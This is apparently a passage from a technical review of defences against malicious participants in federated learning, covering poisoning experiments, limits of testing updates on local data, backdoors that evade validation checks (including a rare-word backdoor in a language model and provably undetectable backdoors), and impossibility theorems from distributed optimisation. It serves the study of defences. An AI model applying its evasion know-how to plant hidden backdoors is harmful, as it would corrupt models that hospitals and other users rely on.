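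Their guarantee requires the same participants to be malicious throughout. If attackers could change places with honest participants between rounds, the server could learn nothing from a participant's history, and the minimum error would apply to every algorithm. Ozfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, also got around the clipping rule by using the reference that the server sends to all participants, including the attackers. They proposed varying the reference at random to prevent this. Raynal and Troncoso reply that this stops one attack and that another must exist if participants can still learn. Their reply relies on Theorem V.1, which is about whether attacks can be detected, not how much damage they do.

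### Experiments on handwritten digits

Raynal and Troncoso tested self-centred clipping, Multi-Krum and norm bounding on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two of the 20 participants, or 10 per cent, were malicious. Multi-Krum's designers had tested it with 45 per cent, and the designers of self-centred clipping had tested theirs with 22 per cent. Training lasted 50 epochs, or rounds. The attackers cancelled the honest participants' contributions in order to pull the model towards one with all-zero weights, which gives the same output for every input. Clipping and norm bounding both used δ = 1, while Multi-Krum kept the 11 or 12 updates with the best scores.

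With IID data, the honest participants' accuracy rose under all three rules, but their models also drifted slowly towards the attackers' target. With non-IID data, accuracy didn't rise under any rule, and the models approached the target faster. Multi-Krum did worst, with the models' distance from the target falling almost to zero. One likely reason is that Multi-Krum ranks updates without limiting their length, so any false update it accepts keeps its full length.

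Raynal and Troncoso then varied the threshold of self-centred clipping. They measured learning in runs without attackers and manipulation in runs with them. The second column below gives the largest possible sum of the two attackers' pushes.

| Threshold δ | Largest total push in 50 epochs | Learning without attackers | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | no rise in accuracy | very slow movement towards the target |
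| 1 | 5 | accuracy rises but does not reach its best | partial movement towards the target |
| 5 | 25 | fast | models almost reach the target just before epoch 50 |

None of the three values of δ allowed fast learning while keeping the attackers out, which is expected if the threshold limits honest and malicious updates alike. Raynal and Troncoso describe the speeds of learning and of the attack as both proportional to δ, but three settings are too few to establish this. Halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 stopped learning within the time available, whereas a proportional relationship would only have halved its speed. They also think the attackers had enough influence at δ = 1 to control a few weights and plant a hidden error. This is plausible, but the runs did not test it, because the attack they used dragged the whole model towards zero.

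Fifty epochs are too few to support Raynal and Troncoso's inference from the trend that the attack would eventually succeed on IID data. If honest updates undo 1 per cent of the displacement each round, the model will still be drifting steadily after 50 rounds, but it will eventually stop at twice the distance an unopposed attack would have covered in those 50 rounds. The attack succeeds only if the target is nearer than that stopping point.

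The complete failure on non-IID data is harder to interpret because the accuracies come from runs under attack. Without the same runs free of attackers, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the attack and how much to the data or the threshold. The results for δ = 0.5 show that a threshold can prevent learning by itself. He et al., who designed self-centred clipping, also trained on non-IID MNIST data with two attackers and a threshold of 1, and their honest participants did learn. They used momentum and tested several different attacks. But their networks had only 9 or 10 honest participants with few connections, and the attackers were linked to only some of them, whereas Raynal and Troncoso's attackers could reach everyone. The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that non-IID data do not always lead to failure.

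All of Raynal and Troncoso's attacks on these rules also assume that the malicious participants see everyone else's updates before sending their own. In a peer-to-peer network where everyone is connected, a participant can do this by sending its update last. In federated learning, participants normally send their updates only to the server. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that a fixed schedule could hinder the attackers, but they cite earlier work in which attackers estimated the current updates from previous rounds and were almost as effective.

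### A threshold calculated from the network

A participant can recalculate the threshold δ in every epoch instead of fixing it in advance. It bases δ on how far its neighbours' models lie from its own, so that δ follows the spread of the honest models. Raynal and Troncoso tested a version that uses the root-mean-square distance to all neighbours. When attackers sent models that increased the apparent disagreement, the average threshold nearly tripled. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that later poisoning would go three times as fast and that a threshold based on information from the network gives attackers another way to attack.

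Their result applies to the formula they tested, but the adaptive rule that He and colleagues recommend differs by leaving out the most distant neighbours, up to the share of mixing weight that attackers might hold. In the earlier example, a participant has the value 2 and its neighbours send 1, 4, 5 and 488. Its threshold is about 217 if it counts everyone, including itself, and about 1.7 if it leaves out the furthest neighbour. As long as the attackers hold no more weight than the rule assumes, they cannot raise the threshold above the value that the honest models alone would give. The rule excludes an attacker's model if it is extreme, and one close enough to be counted can only replace an honest model that is further away.

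Stephan's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2025), also supports adaptive thresholds. It identifies limitations of fixed clipping and introduces ARC, an adaptive method that provably preserves the robustness guarantees of the aggregator it is used with. In the experiments, ARC improved results most when attackers were present and data were heterogeneous. A threshold can adapt without letting attackers control it, although it still does not show which updates are false.

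### Diabetes prediction and steering

To show the practical effect of manipulation, Raynal and Troncoso reproduced two published applications of collaborative learning and attacked them in the same way. One predicts diabetes from medical measurements. In this test, 614 patient records were distributed at random among ten participants, two of them malicious, with each holding between 39 and 80. Under each of the three rules, the error rate settled at 32 per cent, equal to the best result in the original work, so the error rate alone would suggest that the defence had succeeded.

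The honest participants' final models classed every patient as healthy. Their error rate was 32 per cent only because about that share of the test patients had diabetes. Out of 100 such patients, these models would miss all 32 with the disease. Another model with the same error rate might miss 16 of them and wrongly diagnose 16 healthy people, which would make it at least somewhat useful. But this failure is easy to discover, because anyone who looked at the predictions would notice that the models never diagnose diabetes.

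The other application predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. Eleven vehicles split the data equally, and one of them was malicious. The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, stalled at about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original work. Under Multi-Krum and norm bounding, the final model always steered straight ahead. Under self-centred clipping, every honest vehicle's model turned much less than it should have.

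The comparison with 0.107 is unfair, because the original model trained for 3,000 epochs and the attacked ones for only 300. The error had stopped falling, which suggests that more training would not have helped, but a model trained for 300 epochs without an attacker would be a better comparison. In the diabetes experiment, Raynal and Troncoso likewise compare the error rate with the published one rather than with an attack-free run of their own, and a model that has barely trained on a few hundred records may class everyone as healthy even without an attack. The constant predictions are stronger evidence than the error rates, because a model with all its weights at zero would produce them. They make it likely that the attack worked, but without attack-free runs it is uncertain how much of the failure the attack caused.

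## Why can participants not simply test each update on their own data?

Testing the manipulated diabetes models on a few diabetic patients would have revealed the attack, however ordinary the weights looked. Behaviour-based aggregators do this kind of check routinely by running the model and measuring its errors. The check works fairly well against untargeted poisoning, which *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) describes as fairly easy to detect from the model's accuracy on validation data (labelled examples set aside for testing).

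But the behaviour theorem (Raynal and Troncoso's Theorem VI.1) implies that the participants who most need to test updates on their own data are the least able to do so.

### The proof of Theorem VI.1

The proof sketch borrows an idea from learning theory. A dataset S is *ε-representative* of the domain 𝒟 if, for every model h that the participant might train, the average loss on S is within ε of the average loss over the whole domain:

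$$\left|L_S(h)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } h .$$

Suppose a participant holds such a dataset. Let h with the subscript S be the model with the lowest loss on S, and h\* the best model over the whole domain. Then

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h_S)\;\le\;L_S(h_S)+\varepsilon\;\le\;L_S(h^*)+\varepsilon\;\le\;L_{\mathcal{D}}(h^*)+2\varepsilon .$$

The first and last steps use representativeness, and the middle step holds because the participant chose a model with the lowest loss on S. By training alone, the participant comes within 2ε of the best possible model, so it has almost nothing to learn from others.

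A participant can test updates well if the losses it measures on its own data are close to the true losses. An update's score is the difference in loss between the models with and without it, so if each measured loss is off by at most ε, the score is off by at most 2ε. Suppose the loss is the error rate, ε is one percentage point, and the participant rejects any update that appears to raise the error rate. It will reject an update that truly raises the error rate by three points, because the measured increase will be at least one point. But an update that truly raises the error rate by one point may appear to lower it by one, and the participant would then accept it.

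The other half of the sketch considers a participant that would gain a lot from someone else's data. Raynal and Troncoso infer that those data cover a part of the domain that the participant's own data do not represent. The participant therefore misjudges how updates behave there when it tests them locally, and makes mistakes in the detection game. The small hospital that has only children's records is an example of such a participant.

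The sketch shows that testing and learning both depend on how well the local data represent the domain. The theorem calls the two chances of winning "proportional", but no step in the sketch fixes a ratio between them. A participant with representative data may learn almost perfectly alone and still do little better than guess in the detection game if every update it receives lies very close to the threshold, although its mistakes would then do it little harm.

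The fact that a participant would gain from more data also doesn't imply that it is missing part of the domain. It may have examples of every kind of input but too few to train a complicated model. More data would then help it greatly, even though its tests already cover every kind of input. And a participant that is missing part of the domain can still detect a harmful update unless the harm is confined to that part. For example, a participant that holds only zeros and ones will notice an update that makes the model misread every digit.

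### Mistakes about honest updates

Raynal and Troncoso tested the theorem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten participants. Nine each held a random sample of 5 to 15 per cent of the training images. The tenth was the test subject and judged updates with either RD-SVM or error-rate rejection.

The experiment varied the test subject's data in two ways. In one series, the test subject held only images of zeros at first, then zeros and ones, and so on up to all ten digits. In the other, it held a random sample that grew from 0.1 per cent of the training images to 1 per cent, 10 per cent and eventually all of them. Raynal and Troncoso ran both series twice, first with the test subject as a member of a peer-to-peer network and then as the server in federated learning.

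All the participants were honest. Raynal and Troncoso counted an update as harmful if its true score exceeded the threshold. They calculated the true score on the whole of MNIST, including images that no participant held. As the test subject's knowledge grew, its judgements improved and its learning potential shrank. When its knowledge grew digit by digit, its accuracy rose sharply only once it held eight of the ten digits. Even with all the training images, it made some mistakes, because the true score also depended on images outside that set. The server's results followed the same pattern.

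When the test subject held a random 10 per cent of the images, an equal share among ten participants, it accepted 31.5 per cent of the harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9 per cent under error-rate rejection. When it had images of only two digits, about half of the updates it accepted were harmful. Raynal and Troncoso expect an attacker who tries to avoid detection to succeed much more often, which is likely, although they did not test it.

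These rates count mistakes but don't measure how much damage each one does. RD-SVM's rule classes an update as "harmful" if the neighbour's model has even a slightly higher loss than the participant's own, and among honest participants with similar data, many models will be slightly worse or slightly better. Accepting a model that is 0.1 points worse therefore counts as much as accepting a useless one.

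The experiment also changes both learning and testing by varying the amount of local data, so it can show that they move together but not that one limits the other. Ten per cent of MNIST is about 6,000 images, enough to train a small network to classify well over 90 per cent of digits correctly. The participant with that much data had little left to learn, yet it still accepted about a third of the harmful updates. Its mistakes probably had more to do with how close those updates were to the threshold than with how much it needed its partners.

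### How much data does a test need?

To judge an update, a participant needs only enough data to compare two models correctly. This takes far fewer examples than representing the domain for every model it might train.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number. To measure the error rate of one fixed model to within ε, with a probability of at most α of missing by more, it is enough to test the model on

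$$m=\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}$$

random examples. For a margin of five percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, m is 738. The formula contains nothing about the model, so the number is the same for one with a hundred weights and one with a hundred billion.

The amount of data needed for learning does depend on how flexible the class of models is. This flexibility is measured by the *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of two labels. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) studied how much data a verifier needs to check a model proposed by someone it does not trust. If some model in the class makes no errors, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, while learning needs at least on the order of d/ε. The gap can be arbitrarily large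 because d has no upper limit.

The gap narrows if even the best model makes errors and the verifier wants to know whether the proposed model is close to the best. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a model with an error rate of 15 per cent may be excellent or very poor compared with the others in its class, and measuring its error rate precisely does not settle which. The person proposing the model can help by supplying evidence, which the verifier can check, that no other model does much better. For one class of models, this reduced the number of examples the verifier needs to about the square root of the number needed for learning. For another class, it saved almost nothing. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, then proved that the saving is at most quadratic for any class, because the verifier always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples.

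| Task | Examples needed, leaving out constant factors | With ε = 0.05 and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| measure the error rate of one fixed model | 1/ε² | 400 |
| check that a model is nearly the best in its class | at least √d/ε² | at least 40,000 |
| learn a model that is nearly the best in its class | d/ε² | 4,000,000 |

The last column omits constants, so it is useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. Behaviour-based aggregators perform the least demanding of the three tasks, because they compare an update with a given reference rather than with the best possible model.

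This is a serious objection to the usual reading of Theorem VI.1. If the small hospital had 740 records drawn at random from all patients, instead of 200 records of children, it might still have far too few to train a good diagnostic model, and so have much to learn. But it could easily see that the poisoned update raised the error rate from 18 to 33 per cent and that the honest one lowered it to 8. A participant can therefore test updates well and still gain a great deal from collaboration.

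Five points is a coarse margin, since one round of training may change the error rate by much less. By the same formula, a margin of one point requires about 18,400 examples, and a margin of half a point about 74,000. Aggregators can use fewer examples because they test both models on the same ones, and examples on which the models give the same answer add no noise to the comparison. If an update changes the answer on 1 per cent of inputs, about 1,500 random examples are enough to measure the change in the error rate to within half a point.

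By the same formula, the test subject in the MNIST experiment, with 6,000 random images, could measure each error rate to within about 1.8 points. Error-rate rejection would therefore rarely have accepted an update that raised the error rate by more than 3.5 points, so most of the harmful updates it accepted were probably mild.

A recent experiment supports the objection for crude attacks. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, gave a coordinator 1,000 random MNIST images to judge updates to a model of 105,866 weights. Ten of the 50 participants were malicious and trained on data in which each digit was labelled as the next one. With moderately heterogeneous data, the coordinator rejected 95.8 per cent of the malicious updates and kept 90.3 per cent of the honest ones. The screened model ended with an average accuracy of 98.4 per cent, compared with 73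 per cent for the model built by plain averaging. The coordinator also checked the direction and length of each update, so the improvement was not due to testing alone.

Even if a participant's data are a perfect random sample, testing an update on them can only show whether it improves the current model, not whether training could have improved the model further. The test therefore cannot detect an attacker who keeps the shared model's error rate at 15 per cent when 5 per cent was possible.

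### Local data are not a random sample

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test examples are drawn at random from the inputs the model will be used on. But participants in collaborative learning usually have only data from their own patients, customers or roads, and the differences between these datasets are a main reason to collaborate.

Suppose a participant's data cover only a share c of the domain, and its tests find that the model has an error rate of e on that share. The error rate over the whole domain can then be anything from c × e to c × e + (1 − c). If the data cover 90 per cent of cases and the model errs on 5 per cent of those, its overall error rate lies between 4.5 and 14.5 per cent. Testing on more examples of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of e but does not narrow this range.

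An uneven sample is much less of a problem than an incomplete one. *VARS-FL* (2026) describes a way to select participants in networks of connected devices. The server scores each participant by how much its update lowers the loss on a validation set. Replacing that set with one containing equal numbers from every class changed the final accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points. *VARS-FL* attributes this to the score being a difference between two losses on the same data. But both sets contained every class, so the comparison did not test an incomplete sample. If a fifth of the small hospital's patients were old, the poisoned update would raise its measured error rate by 6 points instead of the true 15, and the hospital would still notice.

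Heterogeneity also makes honest updates look bad. A hospital that treats only children may send an update that makes the model worse for old people when applied alone, but improves the model when averaged with the others. A rule that accepts an update only if it raises accuracy on a common test set would reject it. Shrestha and Joshi therefore compared each update's performance with the median for its round and rejected only those that did far worse. When they made the data severely heterogeneous, the coordinator still caught 88.6 per cent of malicious updates but kept only 76.9 per cent of honest ones, although its test images were a random sample of all digits. A version that gave suspicious participants less weight but rejected nobody reached a slightly higher accuracy, 96.4 per cent against 95.3.

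The participants could combine their different viewpoints by testing the shared model together. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) had ten randomly chosen participants test each new model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it. Some honest voters judge wrongly because their data are unrepresentative, so a simple majority would give malicious voters too much influence. The number of votes needed to reject a model has to allow for both mistaken and malicious votes. Voting also lets participants who may lie about their results share in the decision.

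### Repeated tests wear out a test set

The figure of 738 examples applies to a model chosen without reference to the test data. If a participant wants to test several models that were all fixed in advance, the requirement grows slowly. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the formula for T models as

$$m=\frac{\ln(2T/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^{2}} .$$

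A participant that tests 10 updates in each of 50 rounds tests 500 models. By this formula, it needs about 1,980 examples for the same margin and confidence.

But the updates are not fixed in advance, because each round starts from a model that depends on which updates passed the previous tests. Later updates therefore depend on the test data too, and a model can do well on the test set because earlier choices fitted it to those examples. Drawing a new random test set every time would avoid this, but 500 sets of 1,980 examples would require about 990,000 examples, and a participant with that much data might not need partners.

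The effect can arise without an attacker. With 740 test examples and a true error rate of 10 per cent, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.1 points. If a participant tests 100 equally good models whose errors are unrelated, the one that scores best will look nearly 3 points better than it is. An attacker who can tell which updates a participant accepted can exploit the same effect. In a peer-to-peer network, the attacker can partly infer this from the models the participant sends out, because they incorporate the updates it accepted.

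When participants test updates on their own training data, the test favours their own models from the start, because a model usually does better on the examples it was trained on than on new ones. A rule such as RD-SVM, which compares a neighbour's model with the participant's own, may therefore reject a neighbour's model that is actually better.

Statisticians have partial remedies for overfitting to a reused test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method that provably avoids it while checking many models on the same test set, even when each model is chosen after seeing earlier results. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of questions that mechanisms with such strong guarantees can answer grows at most with the square of the dataset's size. This may be enough for a few hundred or thousand updates, so a participant with a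 good test set can manage the overfitting from reuse, but none of these methods adds examples that the test set lacks.

### Rare inputs escape the test

Targeted poisoning exploits the lack of rare cases in a participant's data, as in the earlier example of a model that fails on one patient in 2,000. Even if the attack affects everyone with a condition found in one person in 1,000, a random sample of 740 patients has about a 48 per cent chance of containing none of them. A participant would need about 3,000 records for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

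Including one patient with the condition in the test data is still not enough, because the failure raises the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Honest updates also change some answers, improving a few and worsening a few. If these ordinary changes affect 1 per cent of patients, the participant needs about 38,000 random records to distinguish a rise of 0.1 points from noise. Testing a dozen patients with the condition would reveal the failure, but the participant doesn't know which condition to check and cannot test separately for every combination of features that an attacker might choose.

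*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that made a language model misbehave on inputs containing rare words. The attack did not significantly change accuracy on ordinary inputs, so checking accuracy on a validation set could not expose it. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues studied errors planted on inputs that are easy to classify but unlikely to appear in training or test data, such as photographs of one airline's planes. They found that attempts to filter out the attackers also removed honest participants with unusual data. Those participants may be the only ones with the examples needed to expose the attack.

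A planted error, or *backdoor*, can still affect a model's results on other inputs. Andreina and colleagues had participants vote on each new model after comparing its error rates for each class with those of recently accepted models. The voters could not measure the backdoor directly, because only the attacker knew which inputs triggered it. In one test, the attacker made an image classifier label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and no voter had such a picture. When voters used a history of 20 earlier models and five votes were needed to reject a new one, they caught every attack and rejected at most 3 per cent of genuine models. A server testing alone rejected between 11 and 19 per cent of genuine models.

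The result depends on the attack being visible in the class averages. The attacker in these tests tried to make a large change by replacing the whole shared model in one round. When the attacker adjusted its update to pass the same test on its own data, the voters missed up to 11 per cent of attacks and the server alone missed up to 33 per cent, though each setting involved only a few attacks. An attacker who spread the change over many rounds would probably cause smaller side effects in each round.

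Stronger results show that some backdoors would escape any practical test. Wang and colleagues proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every model, although many backdoors may be easy to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to construct backdoors that no observer with realistic computing power can detect. Their result does not carry over directly to federated learning, because their attacker trains the entire model, whereas a malicious participant controls only its own update, which the server averages with the others.

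*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies how detection relates to learning in a formal game. An attacker chooses a model and then receives a randomly drawn input, the trigger. The attacker must alter the model so that its answer changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. A defender then receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which.

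With unlimited computing time, the defender's best strategy is to learn from the model's answers on other inputs what its answer on this one should be, and to compare that with its actual answer. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of failure is then of the order of d × ε, capped at the failure rate of guessing, where d is again the VC dimension. Detection is therefore tied to learning, much as Raynal and Troncoso claim for their own game. With limited computing time, a defender can efficiently defend every class of models it can efficiently learn, as well as some classes it can't.

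In this game, a smaller ε also helps the defender rather than the attacker, because the altered model still gives the original answers almost everywhere, and those answers are good evidence of what the answer on the trigger should have been. The defender has to judge only one input, when it arrives, whereas a participant who tests an update has to find the dangerous input among all possible ones. When it uses the model, a hospital might therefore catch some errors that it could not have caught during training.

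This advantage depends on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose the trigger, as a targeted attacker does, defence would be impossible in general, because nothing would distinguish the original model from the altered one. A participant in collaborative learning is slightly better off, since it knows which model came before the update and can see which answers changed. But training is supposed to change answers, so the participant cannot tell whether a change is an improvement unless it already knows the right answer. It has the most to learn from others on inputs where it does not.

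## What do theorems on distributed optimisation prove about the limits?

A server that cannot tell false updates from honest ones may still get a good model by limiting how much any update changes the result. The theory of distributed optimisation studies how good that model can be. Each participant has its own loss function, and the goal is the model with the lowest average loss over the honest participants, the model they would have trained without attackers. The main theorems cover every deterministic method, one that always turns the same reports into the same model, whereas Raynal and Troncoso consider only two families of aggregators.

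### Three participants and one possible liar

Suppose three participants want to agree on a single number. Each has an ideal value, its *optimum*, and its loss is half the squared distance from that value. The number that minimises a group's average loss is the average of the group's optima. They report optima of −6, 0 and 6. The server knows that one of them may be lying, but not which.

Suppose three participants report −6, 0 and 6, and one of them is lying, but the server can't tell which. The honest average is 3 if the liar reported −6, −3 if the liar reported 6, and 0 if the liar reported 0. Any estimate is at least 3 away from either 3 or −3. The safest estimate is 0, which is never more than 3 away from the honest average. Choosing an estimate at random doesn't help, because its distances to 3 and −3 always add up to at least 6, so at least one of them averages 3 or more.

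More computing power or more rounds of training would not help either. The liar can behave throughout exactly as an honest participant with an optimum of −6 would, so the server receives the same messages either way. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states that nobody can distinguish malicious participants from honest ones with outlying losses. Most of the impossibility proofs in this field rest on this *indistinguishability argument*. They describe two situations in which the server receives the same messages but should produce different models.

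An attacker can do damage just by copying an honest update. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe an attack in which all the malicious participants copy the same honest participant. Inspecting the copies could not expose them, because each is identical to an honest update. With 20 honest participants and 5 copies, the copied participant's share of a plain average rises from 5 to 24 per cent. On MNIST, the attack did little damage when the data were IID. With non-IID data, accuracy was 93 per cent for the plain average, 64 per cent for the median and 37 per cent for Krum. The two robust rules did worse than no defence because they favour whatever looks typical, and the copies made one participant's data look typical.

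### When exact protection is possible

According to Liu's *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), Su and Vaidya first posed the problem for models with a single parameter. They showed that no method can always find the honest optimum. With h honest and f malicious participants, a server can at best minimise a weighted average of the honest losses, and it can guarantee a weight clearly above zero to at most h − f of the honest participants. If 4 of 20 participants are malicious, the guarantee covers at most 12 of the 16 honest ones, and the other four may have no influence on the model.

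Gupta and Vaidya (2020) proved in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that exact protection is possible if and only if a condition they call *2f-redundancy* holds. Under this condition, any n − 2f honest participants have exactly the same optimal models as all the honest participants together. The proof assumes that the losses are convex and differentiable and that fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

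The redundancy condition is sufficient because a server that had every reported loss function could use it to find the right optimum. The server would search for a group of n − f participants in which all subgroups of n − 2f have the same optimum. Such a group exists because the honest participants form one. The server may find a different group that contains some attackers, but at most f of its members can be malicious. At least n − 2f are therefore honest, and by the redundancy condition their optimum is the right one.

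The proof that the condition is necessary uses indistinguishability. Suppose that some method always gives exact protection, and compare two runs:

1. In the first run, everyone is honest.
2. In the second, participant i is malicious but sends exactly what it sent in the first.
3. The server sees no difference, so it produces the same model in both runs.
4. That model must minimise the total loss with participant i included and also with i left out. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so participant i's own gradient must be zero as well.

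The model is therefore optimal for participant i, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else. Exact protection is possible only if the same model is optimal for each honest participant separately. Gupta and Vaidya extend the argument from single participants to groups.

For hospitals, 2f-redundancy means that the final model would be the same if any f of the honest hospitals had not taken part, so no group of that size can have anything unique to contribute. This is a rigorous form of the conflict that Raynal and Troncoso describe, and it doesn't depend on privacy or on how the server judges updates. The limit applies even if every participant submits a complete description of its loss function, because an attacker can submit a false one.

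### Redundant groups can still learn

Redundancy is a property of the group, so an individual participant may still have a lot to learn. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) discuss networks of sensors that each observe only part of a system in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. Suppose four sensors are locating an object on a flat surface. Each measures the object's position in only one direction, so on its own it can narrow the position to a line. The four directions all differ, so any two of the lines cross at the object.

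If one sensor reports a false line, the server looks for a point on at least three of the four lines. The true position is on all three honest lines. Any other point on three lines would have to be on at least two honest ones, and those cross only at the true position. The server therefore finds the object exactly, although no sensor could have found it alone. In the learning game's terms, each sensor has a high learning potential and complete protection against one false report.

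The example is consistent with Theorem V.1, under which a participant able to recognise every harmful update has nothing to learn. No sensor has to recognise a false report when it arrives, because the server works out the answer from all the reports together. But the example refutes the broader claim that anyone who learns from others must accept some risk of manipulation. It requires perfect measurements, a known limit on the number of lying sensors and enough overlap between what the honest sensors observe.

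A distance-based rule can also achieve exact protection. In the peer-to-peer method of Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, each participant ignores the f estimates furthest from its own and moves towards the others. It then returns to the nearest model that is optimal for its own data. They proved that all honest participants reach the honest optimum if 2f-redundancy holds and

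$$\frac{f}{n-f}<\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{\lambda}{L}}\right)^{2},$$

where λ is the least curvature of the average honest loss and L is the greatest curvature of any single honest loss.

The right-hand side is largest, at about 0.17, when λ equals L. The method then tolerates 2 malicious participants out of 20. But λ can equal L only if every honest participant's own loss has a single, equally sharp minimum, so each could have found the answer alone. For sensors whose directions are spread evenly over a plane, λ is half of L and the limit falls to about 0.05, or one malicious participant out of 21. The guarantee covers fewer malicious participants as the honest ones depend more on one another. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may tolerate more in practice.

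The network in this theorem is fully connected. Gupta and Vaidya note that participants in such a network can also imitate any server-based method if fewer than a third of them are malicious. The participants do this with a broadcast protocol that prevents an attacker from sending them conflicting messages.

### When honest optima are only close

Real data contain noise, so honest participants rarely have exactly the same optimum. Liu and colleagues therefore define *(2f, ε)-redundancy*, which allows small differences. The optimum of any group of n − f participants must be within ε of the optimum of any of its subgroups with at least n − 2f members. If ε is zero, this is ordinary 2f-redundancy.

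"Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization" (2021) proves that when up to f of n participants may be malicious, no deterministic method can guarantee that the server's model is within ε of the honest optimum unless the participants have (2f, ε)-redundancy. This condition means that the optimum for any n − f participants moves by at most ε when up to f of them are removed. If it holds, a method exists that guarantees a distance of at most 2ε from the honest optimum.

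The proof of the first result generalises the example of three reports, −6, 0 and 6. Suppose the honest participants have optima at 0 and 6. Their joint optimum is 3, which is 3 away from each participant's own optimum, so ε is 3. The attacker reports −6, and the joint optimum of −6 and 0 is −3. The true optimum and this false one are 6 apart, so any answer is at least 3 away from one of them.

The method behind the second result measures how far the optimum of each group of n − f participants lies from those of its subgroups. It outputs the optimum of the group with the smallest distance. In the example, the distance is 3 for the pairs (−6, 0) and (0, 6), and 6 for the pair (−6, 6). The first two tie, and if the server picks the wrong one, it outputs −3 when the correct answer is 3. The error is 6, or 2ε. Outputting 0 would have halved it, so this method is not always the best.

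The method is also impractical, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 participants and 4 attackers, it has to examine 4,845 groups, each with 1,820 subgroups of the smallest size. Participants would also have to send their whole loss functions, which would reveal far more about their data than an update does.

Liu and colleagues therefore also analysed ordinary gradient descent with simple filters. One filter discards the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. If all the honest losses are equally curved in every direction and 2 of 20 participants are malicious, they prove that the final error is at most about 11ε. This practical filter has a much weaker guarantee than the exhaustive search, although its actual error may be far smaller than this bound.

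If every participant draws its data from the same source, exact redundancy holds for the expected losses. Finite samples then cause small differences between the measured optima, and these shrink as the datasets grow. When the sources differ, more data does not remove the resulting differences between the optima.

### Heterogeneity lowers the tolerable number of attackers

Distances between optima are hard to measure during training, so other theorems use differences between gradients. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues measure heterogeneity as the average squared distance of honest participants' gradients from their mean, and assume it never exceeds a fixed limit G². This assumption fails even for simple problems. If a model has one parameter θ, and the gradients of two honest participants are θ and 0, the average squared distance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does.

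Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the differences grow with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\big\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\big\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2 .$$

H is the set of honest participants, L_i is one participant's loss, and L_H is the average honest loss. The average gradient is zero at the honest optimum, so G² limits the disagreement at that point. B² limits how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. In the two-participant example, G can be zero and B² can be 1.

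They proved that a method can guarantee a finite error only if

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that the guaranteed excess loss, meaning the average honest loss above its minimum, can never be smaller than

$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f-B^2f} .$$

Here μ is again the curvature of the average honest loss. The first limit is called the *breakdown point*. If B is zero, it is the familiar one half. For 20 participants, the last factor of the second formula has these values:

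| Malicious participants | B² = 0 | B² = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.333 | no guarantee |
| 9 | 4.5 | no guarantee |

With B² = 3, going from two attackers to three triples the minimum error, and adding a fourth removes any guarantee. B² can be much larger. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives a worst-case limit on B² of 2(L/μ − 1), where L is again the greatest curvature of any honest loss. If L is ten times μ, B² could be as high as 18, which would put the breakdown point at 5 per cent.

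The smallest possible κ in the definition of (f, κ)-robustness is f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent using an aggregator with this κ ends with an excess loss of at most four times the lower bound. They knew of no rule that reaches this κ exactly, but several rules come within a constant factor of it if the server first averages each update with its nearest neighbours.

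If the reports are −6, 0 and 6 and G² is 9, the honest reports must be either (−6, 0) or (0, 6), because the pair (−6, 6) and the full set of three both disagree by more than G² allows. The true average is therefore −3 or 3. The best answer, 0, is 3 away from either, so its excess loss is 4.5. This equals the upper bound, while the lower bound is 1.125.

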